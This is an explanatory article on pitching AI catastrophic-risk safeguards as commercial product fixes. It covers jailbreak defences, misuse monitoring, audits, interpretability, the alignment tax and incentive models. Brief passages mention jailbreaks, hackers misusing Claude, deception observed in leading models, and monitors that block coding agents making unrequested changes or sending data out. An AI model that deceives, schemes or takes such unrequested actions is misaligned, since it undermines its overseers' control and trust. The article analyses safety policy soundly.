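# Selling catastrophic-risk safeguards as fixes for today's product problems

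## What does selling a safeguard as a product fix mean?

Selling a safeguard as a product fix means arguing that companies should adopt a measure against AI catastrophe because it also solves a problem they and their customers have today. A safeguard is any technical or organisational measure for lowering a risk from an AI system. Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI will cause mass casualties or a lasting loss of human control. A product problem is a smaller, present fault or abuse that loses a company money or customers or damages its reputation, such as a chatbot that leaks a client's files or a fraudster who runs scams through a paid account. Supporters of the approach expect companies to spend money on fixing product problems that they would not spend on preventing catastrophe, while critics expect the resulting safeguards to do little beyond fixing the product problem.

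Anthony Aguirre made a pitch of this kind to a Canadian parliamentary committee on 2 February 2026. Aguirre is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. According to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics' *Evidence* (2026), he began by warning that AI might soon carry out AI research by itself and improve into superintelligence, a system that outcompetes humanity as a whole and that its developers could not control for long. He wanted a ban on building one until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public had accepted it. Michael Barrett, a Conservative member, then pointed out that industry and government in Canada wanted faster commercialisation, and asked what the minimum guardrails were. Aguirre replied that the supposed tension between safety and a productive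 rollout was an industry talking point, and said, "I think these are actually the same thing." He said the main barrier to adoption was that people "simply don't trust" AI systems. He proposed independent testing before sale, as in the drug industry, where companies seek profit but must still prove their products safe and effective.

That is a business case, an argument that a safeguard pays for itself through sales, savings or avoided losses. It covers only part of what Aguirre had asked for. A hospital buying a cancer-detection tool has good reason to want it independently tested, but no commercial reason to want a ban on superintelligence. Aguirre connects the two by predicting that approving tools for stated purposes would steer companies away from all-purpose systems that replace people, but the point about trust doesn't support that prediction.

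Canadian figures only weakly support Aguirre's factual claim about distrust. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026), based on responses from 9,251 businesses and organisations, reports that 40.0% of businesses called AI irrelevant to what they do. Cybersecurity or privacy concerns were the leading barrier, at 13.4%, followed by cost at 10.6%. An earlier Statistics Canada analysis, for the third quarter of 2025, found that 78.1% of businesses with no plans to adopt AI answered "not relevant". The "not relevant" answers don't refute Aguirre, because an owner who thinks AI is unreliable may well call it irrelevant. But the share citing security or privacy rises to 30.0% among businesses with 100 or more employees, and it is nearly as high in health care. The pitch probably fits large firms and holders of sensitive data better than it fits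 the economy as a whole.

### One safeguard, two uses

Present faults and catastrophes can share a cause, so one measure may address both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists both "reliability challenges" and "loss of control" under risks from malfunctions. The threshold for catastrophic harm also depends on who sets it, and California's legislators set it fairly low. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the state's law on large AI developers, defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

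Four safeguards come up most often in pitches. One is protection against jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its developer trained or set it to refuse. The usual defences include a safety classifier, a separate model or detector that screens inputs and outputs for prohibited content. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, reported that many corporate customers of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, find Claude harder to push into giving bioweapon instructions, revealing company secrets or producing hate speech. Only the bioweapon instructions threaten mass casualties, while leaked secrets and hate speech are problems that a bank's legal department worries about.

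Misuse monitoring means checking how a model is used, often across many requests, for signs of abuse. It can catch what screening single messages misses, because someone planning an attack can split the work into harmless-looking questions. Kahn reported that Anthropic's threat intelligence group caught hackers from China using Claude to break into the networks of Vietnamese critical infrastructure, and North Koreans relying on it to get IT jobs at American companies under false pretences. The same kind of monitoring can therefore serve both national security and ordinary employers.

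An audit is an examination of a system or company by someone other than the team that built it. It can help guard against catastrophic risk because a developer may misjudge or hide what its model can do. Commercial demand for audits arises for other reasons. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, from the British industry body techUK, describes investors who require assurance evidence in due diligence, insurers who weigh it in coverage decisions, and procurement teams that are starting to write AI governance into contracts.

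Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Researchers hope it can reveal when a model that behaves well in tests is pursuing some other aim, which examining its outputs would miss. The US government gave a different reason for funding the work in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. In the passage that appears in Insurance Journal's *‘AI Action Plan’ Does Not Address AGI, Superintelligence, or Alternate Intelligence* (2025), the government argues that models whose outputs nobody can explain are hard to predict, and therefore hard to use in defence and wherever lives are at stake. LawAI, a legal institute concerned with risks from advanced AI, also welcomed the plan's recommendations on interpretability, but because they were likely to help the security of frontier systems.

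| Safeguard | Catastrophic danger | Problem it can be sold against | What a paying customer may not ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak defences | Step-by-step help with a biological or chemical weapon | Brand damage, leaked secrets, abusive output | Protection against rare weapons requests that never come from its own users |
| Misuse monitoring | An attacker assembling a weapon or a major cyberattack piece by piece | Fraud, stolen credentials, abuse of accounts | Detection of attackers who pay their bills and harm strangers |
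| Audits | A developer missing or concealing a dangerous capability | Procurement checks, due diligence, insurance | Tests for loss of control |
| Interpretability | A model hiding its aims from its developers | Unreliable or unexplained output | A search for hidden aims in a model that already works well |

The last column shows where problems would start. A safeguard can serve both uses when a company installs it, but whoever is paying for it may care about only one.

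### A benefit, a claim and a label

"Safety sells" can describe several situations that call for different evidence. In the simplest, the safeguard saves or earns money, by cutting fraud losses or winning a contract, whether or not anyone advertises that it does. Researchers call such a measure an alignment windfall, in contrast to the alignment tax, which is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of making a system safe. Salesforce's Nick Johnston told Kahn that the firm's own customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it towards Anthropic because they felt its model was more secure. This is a business partner's account of how other people felt, but it does concern choices buyers made.

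A seller can also claim that a safeguard pays when it doesn't, or when nobody knows whether it does. Anthropic's sales are a poor test of the claim. Kahn himself attributes the company's success with businesses largely to better performance on the tasks they care about, above all coding, and the head of AI products at the design company Figma praised Claude's code generation in explaining why he chose it. If a model is both safer and better at programming than its rivals, we can't tell from revenue alone which quality customers were paying for.

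Companies can also present ordinary product improvement as safety. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, described the customer's question to Kahn as "Does the model do what you asked it to do?", and Anthropic's executives treat that reliability as nearly inseparable from safety. Some of it is, but a model that follows instructions more dependably will also follow a poisoner's instructions more dependably unless something else stops it. Critics call it safetywashing when general improvement or minor measures are presented as progress on safety. The word implies an intent to mislead, which is often hard to prove, and a company may sincerely believe that its reliability work lowers catastrophic risk.

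Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has described where she thinks safety stops being good for business. In a Stanford talk that McDowell (2026) published as a transcript, she said that safety and revenue had until recently been "100% in alignment", since no business wants a model that hallucinates more or produces harmful outputs. She said the tension now is about time. Customers wanted access to the company's new Mythos-class model, but Anthropic held it back because it might help attackers break into computer systems before defenders had patched them. Unlike fixes for the product problems she mentioned earlier, this safeguard delayed access for the customers who were supposed to value it.

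### Who hears the pitch

Executives decide whether a safeguard gets staff and computing power. They mostly hear the pitch in private, and the public gets only their later account. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Kahn that the company had found "synergies" between safety research and models that appeal to businesses. Two months later he admitted that the company struggles to balance safety with profits, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (2026). Both statements may be accurate, the first about the average safeguard and the second about the hard cases. Anthropic also publishes more than OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, so the best-documented pitches come from a company that was founded on concern about safety and may not resemble the others.

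Sellers talk to customers about leaks, errors and embarrassment, to investors about liability and lost contracts, and to governments about growth. In the British case, the government itself was promoting audits. A minister told the House of Commons, in UK Parliament's *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance* (2025), that a strong market in AI assurance would raise trust, drive growth and attract businesses that want to adopt AI. The government's technology department, DSIT, counted the size of the British market as a strength in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, but conceded that auditors were struggling to find skilled people and keep up with AI's capabilities. American advocates of interpretability have used similar language. In *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, the Federation of American Scientists repeated a national commission's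 2021 warning that AI systems with a reputation for unreliability would "stall out", because leaders would not adopt them and Congress would not fund them.

Lawmakers are also the audience for a broader version of the argument. The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, proposed that AI policy should emphasize failures that engineers can already measure, so that legislators can act without first taking a position on superintelligence. She expects visible short-term benefits to "legitimize and sustain" spending on existential risk. She answers the objection that today's fixes will not scale by arguing that aviation rules also grew from crude inspections, through decades of learning from failures. The comparison is fair for harms that recur, but much weaker for a loss of control that might happen only once. The time available may also be short. Häggström (2024),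 in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, wanted to drop the labels "near-term" and "long-term" because many experts now think the supposedly distant dangers could arrive within years.

Talking about catastrophic risk can reassure some audiences and put off others. Dario Amodei credits Anthropic's safety-first positioning with reassuring corporate buyers, but Fortune (2026) suggested that his constant talk of risk may contribute to public distrust of AI. White House adviser David Sacks accused the company of playing up threats to win rules that suited it. A company therefore has some reason to describe a safeguard by its present use even if it built the safeguard to prevent a catastrophe, so the public description is a poor guide to the company's motive.

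### Narrowing, substitution and withdrawal

If the business case changes what companies adopt, the change should take one of three forms. The first is narrowing, in which a safeguard comes to cover only the harms that customers or the company feel. For example, a monitoring team might have once looked for both weapons research and fraud, but now set its priorities from the list of fraud losses. Its work has narrowed even if the team has grown.

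Substitution occurs when a weaker, saleable measure replaces a stronger one. The Canadian hearing shows how this could happen. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's chair, urged the committee to require something like clinical trials for children's chatbots. He said such a law would also guard against loss of control, because no company could sell a product without proving that it would not make bioweapons for terrorists or overthrow the government. But David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, had just told the committee that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". If Krueger is right, a regulator applying Tegmark's standard would have to keep the most capable systems off the market or settle for proof of something easier, such as reliability on everyday tasks. Arguing for safeguards on the grounds that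 they speed adoption would push the regulator towards the easier proof.

Withdrawal means that a company drops a safeguard once the business reason for it ends, perhaps because the client who insisted on it has left or rivals are selling well without it.

Calling any of these a distortion requires comparing it with what would have happened otherwise. A jailbreak defence that blocks only hate speech is a gain if the company would otherwise have built nothing, but a loss if the pitch displaced a defence against weapons requests. So the useful cases are those where the safeguard had an earlier, broader version, someone had proposed a stronger one, or the commercial reason lapsed on a known date.

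### Evidence of a company's reasons

Outsiders can often see what a company adopted, but its reasons are harder to determine, and each kind of document is unreliable in a different way. Interviews and speeches are the most plentiful evidence and the weakest, because executives give them partly to sell and reporters then shorten them. The Stanford Daily's *Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei urges students to combine innovation with responsibility* (2026) quoted Amodei's line that safety is "really good for business" without her qualification "until pretty recently", though it went on to report the newer tension between the two.

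Successive versions of a frontier safety policy, a company's published rules on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards, are better evidence. Comparing them shows when the policy changed and exactly how the wording differs, but any reason given is one the company chose to publish. California's SB 53 now requires a large developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and prohibits materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. The law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and it permits redactions for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. These rules make an outright false justification less likely, but a company can still leave out its commercial reason for the change.

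Technical papers give measurements, including the false positive rate, which is how often a safeguard blocks or flags harmless requests. They explain why researchers built something, in terms that suit reviewers, but seldom why managers released it. Securities filings, such as the one Anthropic made in 2026, carry legal liability, so their drafters are careful about facts but also tend to list every conceivable risk and describe each as a threat to revenue. Read alone, filings therefore make companies' motives look entirely commercial.

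Court exhibits come closest to what people said to each other at the time, because the writers of internal emails were usually not writing for the public. But opposing lawyers choose exhibits for the damage they can do, and which conversations become public depends on the subject of the lawsuit. Insiders can fill those gaps by testifying about what they witnessed, though memory, grievance, loyalty and sometimes a shareholding can distort their accounts. Much of this testimony will remain private. SB 53 exempts employee reports made under its whistleblower provisions from California's public records law, and from 2027 the state's attorney general will publish only an anonymised, aggregated account of them each year.

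## Why could a business case speed adoption or distort it?

A business case could speed adoption because safeguards cost money, and a company that expects to earn the money back has less reason to refuse them. It could distort adoption because the most profitable safeguards aren't necessarily the ones that prevent the most harm. Most of the theory about these costs uses the term "alignment tax."

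### What safety costs a company

Alignment here means getting an AI system to do what its developers or users intend, and the alignment tax is what a developer loses by doing so. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* credits the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky and the term's popularity to Paul Christiano, both early researchers on the control of advanced AI. The *Alignment Tax* reference entry on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of this debate, describes two extremes. If there is no tax, a developer has no reason to release an unaligned system. At the maximum tax, aligning the system destroys all of its performance, so the developer must choose between an unaligned system and none. Real safeguards fall between these extremes.

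In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo (2020) separated competition between AI systems into performance, cost and date. Jan Leike, then leading safety work at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax in much the same way in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*.

A performance tax is whatever the aligned model does worse than the unaligned one. Leike proposed measuring it by the extra computing power that the aligned model needs, when it answers, to catch up. If the developer always has to generate two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. (Leike puts it at 40% when a tenth of tasks need the best of four answers. By his own definition it should be 30%, since the unaligned model also has to generate one answer.)

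A development tax covers staff, computing and payments to the people who rate a model's answers. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, was 5–20% of what its predecessor GPT-3 had cost to develop. Most of that cost didn't depend on the model's size, so the tax should become a smaller share of development costs as models grow. A time-to-deployment tax is a delay in release. Alignment training took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3. When Leike wrote, he thought three would be enough, because the company could reuse its data and code. He didn't expect the saving to last, since people can't easily grade a model's work on tasks they struggle with themselves.

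These taxes affect the four safeguards differently. A safety classifier with many false positives is mainly a performance tax. An audit before release delays deployment, as did Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos-class model. Interpretability research is mostly a development cost.

Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers who build on a company's model can easily switch suppliers. His example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with cautious restrictions that hindered some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and attracted more users, though Leike noted that the products also differed in other ways. A monopolist would face some of the same pressure, since each day of delay means lost sales. But he thought a developer using AI for its own alignment research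 might tolerate a performance tax of ten or even a hundred times, because that AI isn't competing for customers. A business case should therefore matter most for the safeguards that customers encounter.

### Safeguards that pay

Some alignment work improves the product, which Leike called a negative performance tax. In OpenAI's comparisons, people on average preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The comparisons left out content restrictions, which may reduce performance.

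People who look for alignment windfalls, meaning safety measures that are also profitable, assume that companies choose among the measures they know about and keep the profitable ones, usually thinking only a few months ahead. A researcher who discovers that a safety measure is profitable therefore doesn't have to ask anyone for a sacrifice. Enthusiasts for a negative alignment tax go further and hope for a technique that makes AI much safer and also so much more capable that no developer can compete without it.

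Critics reply that a technique can improve the average product and still leave a dangerous system easier to build than a safe one. A company can also adopt only the profitable part of a technique. For example, human ratings can train a model both to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, but a company can choose to collect ratings only for helpfulness. And if safety work makes AI more valuable, it attracts investment that brings more dangerous systems sooner. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) also warns that attempts at safety can bring risks sooner, and recommends research that improves safety beyond what would have happened by default.

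Windfalls may not meet that standard, because a profit-seeking company would probably have adopted them eventually. *Safetywashing* (2024) advises safety researchers to work instead on problems that will persist as models get larger. Promoting a windfall still helps if companies haven't noticed it or if adopting it two years earlier matters, but it adds very little when every developer was about to adopt it anyway.

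### Safety as a product

In *The case for AGI safety products*, Marius Hobbhahn argued for building companies around safety measures that also make money. He heads Apollo Research, which studies scheming, where an AI system pursues hidden aims. He uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean systems that can run safety research projects that would take a human expert six months or longer.

Hobbhahn's argument depends on what he calls transfer, meaning that work on today's systems stays useful for AGI. He expects this because he thinks AGI will be a scaled-up version of today's systems. A tool that customers buy to prevent everyday failures also has to work against dangerous ones. Many companies want to stop models from leaking private information, but very few need to know whether a model inside an AI developer is scheming. Hobbhahn concedes that in many ways these problems don't overlap.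 But a company could adapt a well-calibrated monitoring system from leaks to scheming, and customers' data would have helped it improve the system faster. He thinks the market could be large because IT security is about 5–10% of the IT market. He also expected that organisations could usefully spend $10–100 million on computing for automated safety work in 2026 or 2027, and guessed that venture capital would supply it faster than philanthropy.

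Hobbhahn warns that a firm selling safety tests could end up "getting pulled sideways". AI developers may pay more for capability tests or for environments in which to train models. There may also be too few developers to sustain the firm, leading it to turn to corporate customers with everyday needs. He also worries about his own motivated reasoning, because almost every trade of safety for profit comes with some argument that it will help safety later. He would keep theoretical research and most governance work out of for-profit companies, and he considers safety products "an actively bad idea" where market incentives are too far from reducing extreme risks.

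Hobbhahn has a stake in the answer. He published the post alongside the news that Apollo was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Apollo Research's *Apollo's product vision* (2026) announced that the company would begin by monitoring coding agents, AI systems that write and run software with little supervision. According to Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring*, the company's product Watcher checks an agent's actions before they run, blocks risky ones and keeps a record for the customer's security team. The advertised examples of risky actions are making unrequested changes to a live system and sending data where it shouldn't go. Hobbhahn thought monitoring was the most likely case of transfer, but acknowledged that nobody had yet verified this in practice.

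Investors make a broader version of the argument. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, Geoff Ralston proposed to overcome Silicon Valley's contempt for safety by making safety profitable. He compared AI with air travel, which people trust because the industry made it safe, and with cybersecurity, a $300 billion business that he credits with enabling the internet economy. Ralston runs the Safe AI Fund, so he gains if the companies he praises succeed. One of them develops insurance standards for AI agents. Another protects small businesses from hackers, which is useful but has little to do with preventing mass casualties. He conceded that some of the most serious dangers, including misaligned systems, were "unlikely to yield to purely profit-driven solutions" and called for public investment and international cooperation. Both men had an incentive to overstate their case, so their concessions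 are more credible than their forecasts.

In the replies to *The case for AGI safety products*, a commenter who was also considering building monitors worried that they might simply make AI reliable enough to sell. If unreliability is holding customers back, fixing it means more deployment and more money for developers. The commenter suggested asking whether a developer that cared about safety only as far as it was profitable would build the same thing. Hobbhahn answered that good monitors plausibly would make consumer applications more capable, but were unlikely to advance the frontier, where hundreds of people already work full-time. The commenter replied that better applications make it more profitable to develop the next model, an objection Hobbhahn's answer doesn't address.

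Another commenter thought Hobbhahn worried too much about keeping a startup focused on AGI safety. The commenter argued that many successful startups change direction at least once, so a founder could sell whatever customers will buy and return to AGI safety later with more capital and a bigger team. That might work, but Hobbhahn said he was afraid of this kind of reasoning.

### Paying for the task that customers can measure

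When someone has two tasks and only one brings extra pay, the pay affects what they work on as well as how hard they work. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models this problem and introduces it with the example of schoolteachers. Critics of paying teachers by test scores say teachers will drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

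In the two-task version, an agent divides effort between a task that the employer can measure, with some error, and one that it can't measure at all. The employer pays a fixed sum plus a rate α for each unit of measured performance. Provided the agent does some of both tasks, the best rate is:

α = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are the employer's gains from a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured task, respectively. r is the agent's dislike of risk, σ² is the measurement error, and C is the agent's cost of effort. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how fast each task gets harder as the agent does more of it, and C₁₂ is how much harder one task gets as the agent does more of the other. The employer should pay less for the measured task, possibly nothing, if the tasks compete for the agent's attention (C₁₂ is positive), and more if work on one makes the other easier (C₁₂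 is negative).

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of a home renovation, the owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without some of these unmeasured qualities. They assume that the builder can shift effort freely between punctuality and these qualities, and will do a certain amount of work without a bonus. Any bonus for punctuality then draws all the effort into punctuality, so the owner does best to pay a fixed price.

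A bank can measure whether a safeguard fixes faults that customers notice by counting leaked files and wrongly refused requests, but it can't measure whether a safety classifier prevented a catastrophe such as a pandemic. Similarly, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats severe harms differently from ordinary ones because a developer can't wait to observe severe harms before responding.

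In these terms, Hobbhahn's transfer assumption is that C₁₂ is negative. A good interpretability method built for customers makes it easier to search a model for hidden aims. But a researcher can't spend the same afternoon on a customer's bug and on a test for scheming, which raises C₁₂. The balance probably differs between safeguards, depending on whether the commercial and catastrophic-risk uses share tools or only staff.

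The model fits AI companies imperfectly. The employer in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model wants both tasks done and can lower the incentive rate to protect the unmeasured one, whereas nobody sets what customers pay AI companies with catastrophic risk in mind. In the model, people also do some unmeasured work without a bonus, as many teachers do. A commercial incentive can't draw staff away from catastrophic-risk work they weren't doing, so the distortion should be worst in companies founded by people who cared about that risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest putting measurable and unmeasurable tasks in separate jobs and attaching strong incentives only to the measurable ones. An AI company could do this by giving catastrophic-risk work to a team with a fixed budget and no revenue target.

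### A worked example

Suppose a company can install one of two safeguards. Outsiders would suffer nearly all of the harm that either safeguard prevents, so the company leaves that harm out of its calculations. The figures in this example are invented.

| Per year | Weak safeguard | Strong safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $2m | $10m |
| Earnings | $6m | $7m |
| Company's gain or loss | +$4m | −$3m |
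| Gain or loss if it earned nothing | −$2m | −$10m |
| Expected catastrophic harm averted | $1m | $100m |

The company picks the weak safeguard. It would pick neither if neither earned anything, so the business case has added $1m of protection. But it hasn't led the company to adopt the strong safeguard, which averts a hundred times as much harm. The company would prefer the strong one if customers paid more than $14m a year for it, twice the assumed figure, or if a liability rule made the company bear just over 7% of the harm. The company will drop even the weak safeguard if the safeguard's earnings fall below $2m.

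So far the pitch has done a little good, but it does damage if installing the weak safeguard makes the strong one less likely. Suppose there was a 20% chance that lawmakers would have required the strong one. Without the weak safeguard, the expected harm averted is 20% of $100m, or $20m. Suppose the company then installs the weak one and cites it at every hearing, and the chance falls to 10%. The expected harm averted becomes 0.10 × $100m + 0.90 × $1m = $10.9m, which is $9.1m less.

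The break-even probability p solves 100p + (1 − p) = 20, which gives about 19.2%. A fall of less than one percentage point would therefore cancel the gain. Nobody could detect so small a change in a law's prospects, so the harm from substitution could go unnoticed in any single case.

The result depends heavily on how much harm the weak safeguard averts. If it averts w, the strong one averts S and the law's original probability is q, then a fall of w(1 − q)/(S − w) in that probability cancels the weak safeguard's benefit. A weak safeguard that averted $10m could lower the law's probability by almost nine percentage points before it did net harm. One that averted more than $20m would be worth having even if it stopped the law from passing. The weak safeguard could also raise the law's probability, perhaps by giving engineers experience or showing lawmakers that companies can afford a safeguard.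 If the probability rose to 25% and the weak safeguard averted $1m, the expected harm averted would be $25.75m. Framing experiments can show how a pitch changes people's support for a measure, but that support is only one influence on whether a law passes.

### Fixing small failures and causing larger ones

A safeguard that works might also do harm. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) argue in *AI safety* that some safety measures make an existential catastrophe more likely by postponing failure until AI is more powerful. They compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. If a friend gives her chalk when she is four feet up, she will only fall from higher.

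The argument has four premises: a failure will occur; the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the outcome; safety measures raise how powerful AI can be expected to be by then; and people shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse. Cappelen and colleagues exempt many ordinary precautions, such as sterilising surgical instruments, because the instruments don't grow more dangerous over time.

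Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, so their argument doesn't directly apply to product problems such as leaked files or offensive answers. Fixing these problems matters to the argument only if it lets companies build and deploy more powerful systems before the first deadly failure. The fixes could do that by attracting money, since Cappelen and colleagues note that AI that seems safe will draw more funding. Fixing them could also do it by removing the small failures that would have warned everyone.

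The argument depends mostly on the premise that failure is certain. Suppose failure is certain without the safeguard and does 10 units of harm, while failure with the safeguard would do 50. The safeguard makes things five times worse if failure stays certain, but it reduces expected harm if it cuts the chance of failure below 20%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve that much, because fallible people have to implement it, each step towards near-perfect reliability is harder than the last, and a brief lapse is enough for failure when the system is powerful. These are good reasons for pessimism, but they don't show that failure is certain.

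The premises also rank actions only by the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city. Saving the village makes the first attack larger, but it is clearly still right to save it. They agree, but add that the village's destruction might have prompted the town to prepare. It also matters for product fixes whether a small failure would have prompted anyone to prepare. A company preserves the warning if it repairs the fault and publishes the incident, but not if it only hides the symptom.

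Forum commenters on the paper by Cappelen and colleagues asked whether it simply assumed its conclusion. One pointed out that leading safety advocates want developers to pause, which would halt development rather than help it go further. Another remarked that developers were rushing ahead without any promising safety methods, so withholding safeguards might not hold them back. The point about pausing defends safety work in general but not saleable safeguards, because almost everything a company can sell lets development continue. Cappelen and colleagues themselves concede a better defence for some of these safeguards. In their climbing analogy, handles on the rock face would help a climber go up, but she could also grab them if she fell. Monitoring that can shut off a misbehaving system may work the same way.

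### Ordinary resilience as the aim

All of these worries depend on the assumption that preventing catastrophe takes more than ordinary good practice. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject that assumption in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, and want policy to build resilience, the capacity to absorb shocks and limit the damage. A model that writes a persuasive email has no way to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, so they would rely on email filters, browser protections and staff training. Against bioweapons, they would restrict dangerous materials and equipment. They call many resilience measures, including early warning systems and incident reporting, "no regret" policies because they help whatever AI turns out to be.

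Narayanan and Kapoor see commercial adoption as a way of screening AI systems. If a robot tried to steal paperclips because it had been told to fetch them quickly, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before trusting it with anything important. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, narrowing safeguards to today's product problems loses little, because fixing present faults is most of the safety work.

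Screening works on faults that show up early, but less well on a system that behaves well until it has power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, and they treat this deception as an engineering problem for developers to solve. That may be right, but customers have little reason to pay for a solution while the product seems to work. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could settle the matter, though that research could equally show that the risk is real.

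They also don't favour every safeguard that would sell. They consider training models to refuse misuse inherently brittle, so they would not expect jailbreak defences to do much against determined attackers, even if the defences sold well. Much of what they recommend, such as a stronger free press and more technical expertise in government, has no obvious buyer.

### What the record should show

If the alignment tax drives decisions, we would expect companies to relax the safeguards that customers notice most, such as classifiers with many false positives, soon after a rival releases something less restricted. Cheaper versions of a safeguard should also outlast expensive ones. If safeguards often bring commercial windfalls, companies that show no interest in catastrophic risk should adopt the same ones as Anthropic and keep them even when no law requires it. For Hobbhahn's argument to hold,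 tools that companies built for customers must also be used later to reduce the risks from scheming or weapons.

The multitask model predicts that the commercial part of a safeguard will grow while the part aimed at catastrophic risk stagnates, mainly where both rely on the same staff. The effect should be weaker where the two parts share tools or have separately funded teams. If substitution is happening, there should be documents in which a company or lawmaker cites an existing weak measure as a reason against a stronger one. A stronger proposal that failed for unrelated reasons wouldn't be evidence of substitution.

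The delayed-failure account is the hardest to check because the worst outcomes it predicts lie in the future. Before then, it predicts that small incidents will become rarer, that companies will respond by deploying more powerful systems sooner, and that the remaining failures will be more serious. Narayanan and Kapoor's view implies nearly the opposite. If they are right, small failures will lead to redesign, unreliable systems will stay out of important jobs, and defences adopted for everyday reasons will also stop serious attacks. A system that passed its early tests and then did great harm in an important job would count heavily against their view.

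## Does business framing win more support in experiments?

Business framing hasn't reliably won more support than other arguments in experiments, and in one study it made people less willing to back measures that earn nothing. Most of the evidence comes from research on sustainability, climate policy and diversity. Researchers in these experiments change how a measure is described while keeping what it would earn the same. But a company that saves $5 million on fraud after installing monitoring has a reason to keep it that doesn't depend on how it was described. So a pitch that fails in an experiment doesn't show that profitable safeguards fail to spread.

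### Persuading a manager

Employees who want their company to take up a social cause tend to believe they should argue in terms of money. David Mayer, a management professor at the University of Michigan, calls this habit "moral muteness". In a set of slides, Mayer (2016) cited research from 1989 and 2006 in which managers and employees tended not to talk about morality when trying to influence each other.

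Staff who work on responsible AI have had similar reasons to avoid the subject. Ali and colleagues interviewed technology workers for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023). The workers struggled to make ethics a priority for teams focused on product launches. They also found it hard to express ethics in the metrics their companies rewarded, which is the difficulty the multitask model describes. The interviews predate most frontier safety policies. They help explain why staff would turn to product arguments, but they don't show whether those arguments work.

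Mayer, Ashford and colleagues (2019), in *The money or the morals*, used three workplace surveys and an experiment to test the belief that economic language influences managers most. They concluded that moral language has the most influence, especially when employees connect the issue to the organisation's values or mission.

University of Michigan's *Fostering social change at work takes more than money* (2019) describes two of the surveys. One asked 141 working adults about times when they had raised a social issue with management. In the other, which covered 88 employee-manager pairs, employees reported how they had argued, and managers rated how persuasive the employees had been and whether the organisation had responded. Employees who combined moral language with the company's mission were more likely to get time, money and attention for their issue than those who used economic language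 or moral language alone. Mayer thought a purely moral appeal might backfire by drawing attention to how little the issue had to do with the company's main business. The combination seems to work because managers expect to feel guilty if they refuse.

Because managers did the rating, employees could not exaggerate their own success. But the employees chose their own arguments, and they may have saved moral language for managers who already cared. In that case, the manager's existing sympathy would explain both the choice of argument and its success.

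The experiment avoids this problem, but two accounts of the project differ on its result. The researchers asked 170 adults to imagine being supervisors at a manufacturing company where an employee had suggested a green technology. Participants read business and moral arguments for it and rated how persuasive the employee was. Mayer told the university that the economic framing "yielded better results" than the moral one, perhaps because participants thought managers ought to care about the bottom line. The article's abstract cites the experiment as support for moral language. Both accounts could be accurate if economic arguments did better on average while moral arguments improved when they fitted the company's mission. Even then, only the surveys would support the abstract's broader claim that moral language is the most influential.

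In earlier slides, Mayer summarised five studies as showing that the business case had no effect. The project as a whole gives decent evidence that fitting an argument to the company's mission helps, but poor evidence about whether moral arguments work better than business ones.

### Measures that don't pay

A safety team that wins funding with a business case may later need funding for work that has no business case. An experiment in INSEAD Knowledge's *Encouraging Sustainability* suggests that the earlier argument could make the later funding harder to win. The researchers recruited 210 people online from 19 countries, 71% of them in Britain. All worked for an organisation or owned a business, and slightly more than half were managers with authority over staff, budgets or purchasing. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. One group watched videos and read arguments that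 sustainability pays, another heard that companies have a responsibility to society, and a control group heard no argument. Everyone then rated their own motivation to promote sustainability and considered several investments for a hypothetical company. The investments differed in cost, reputational gain and environmental benefit.

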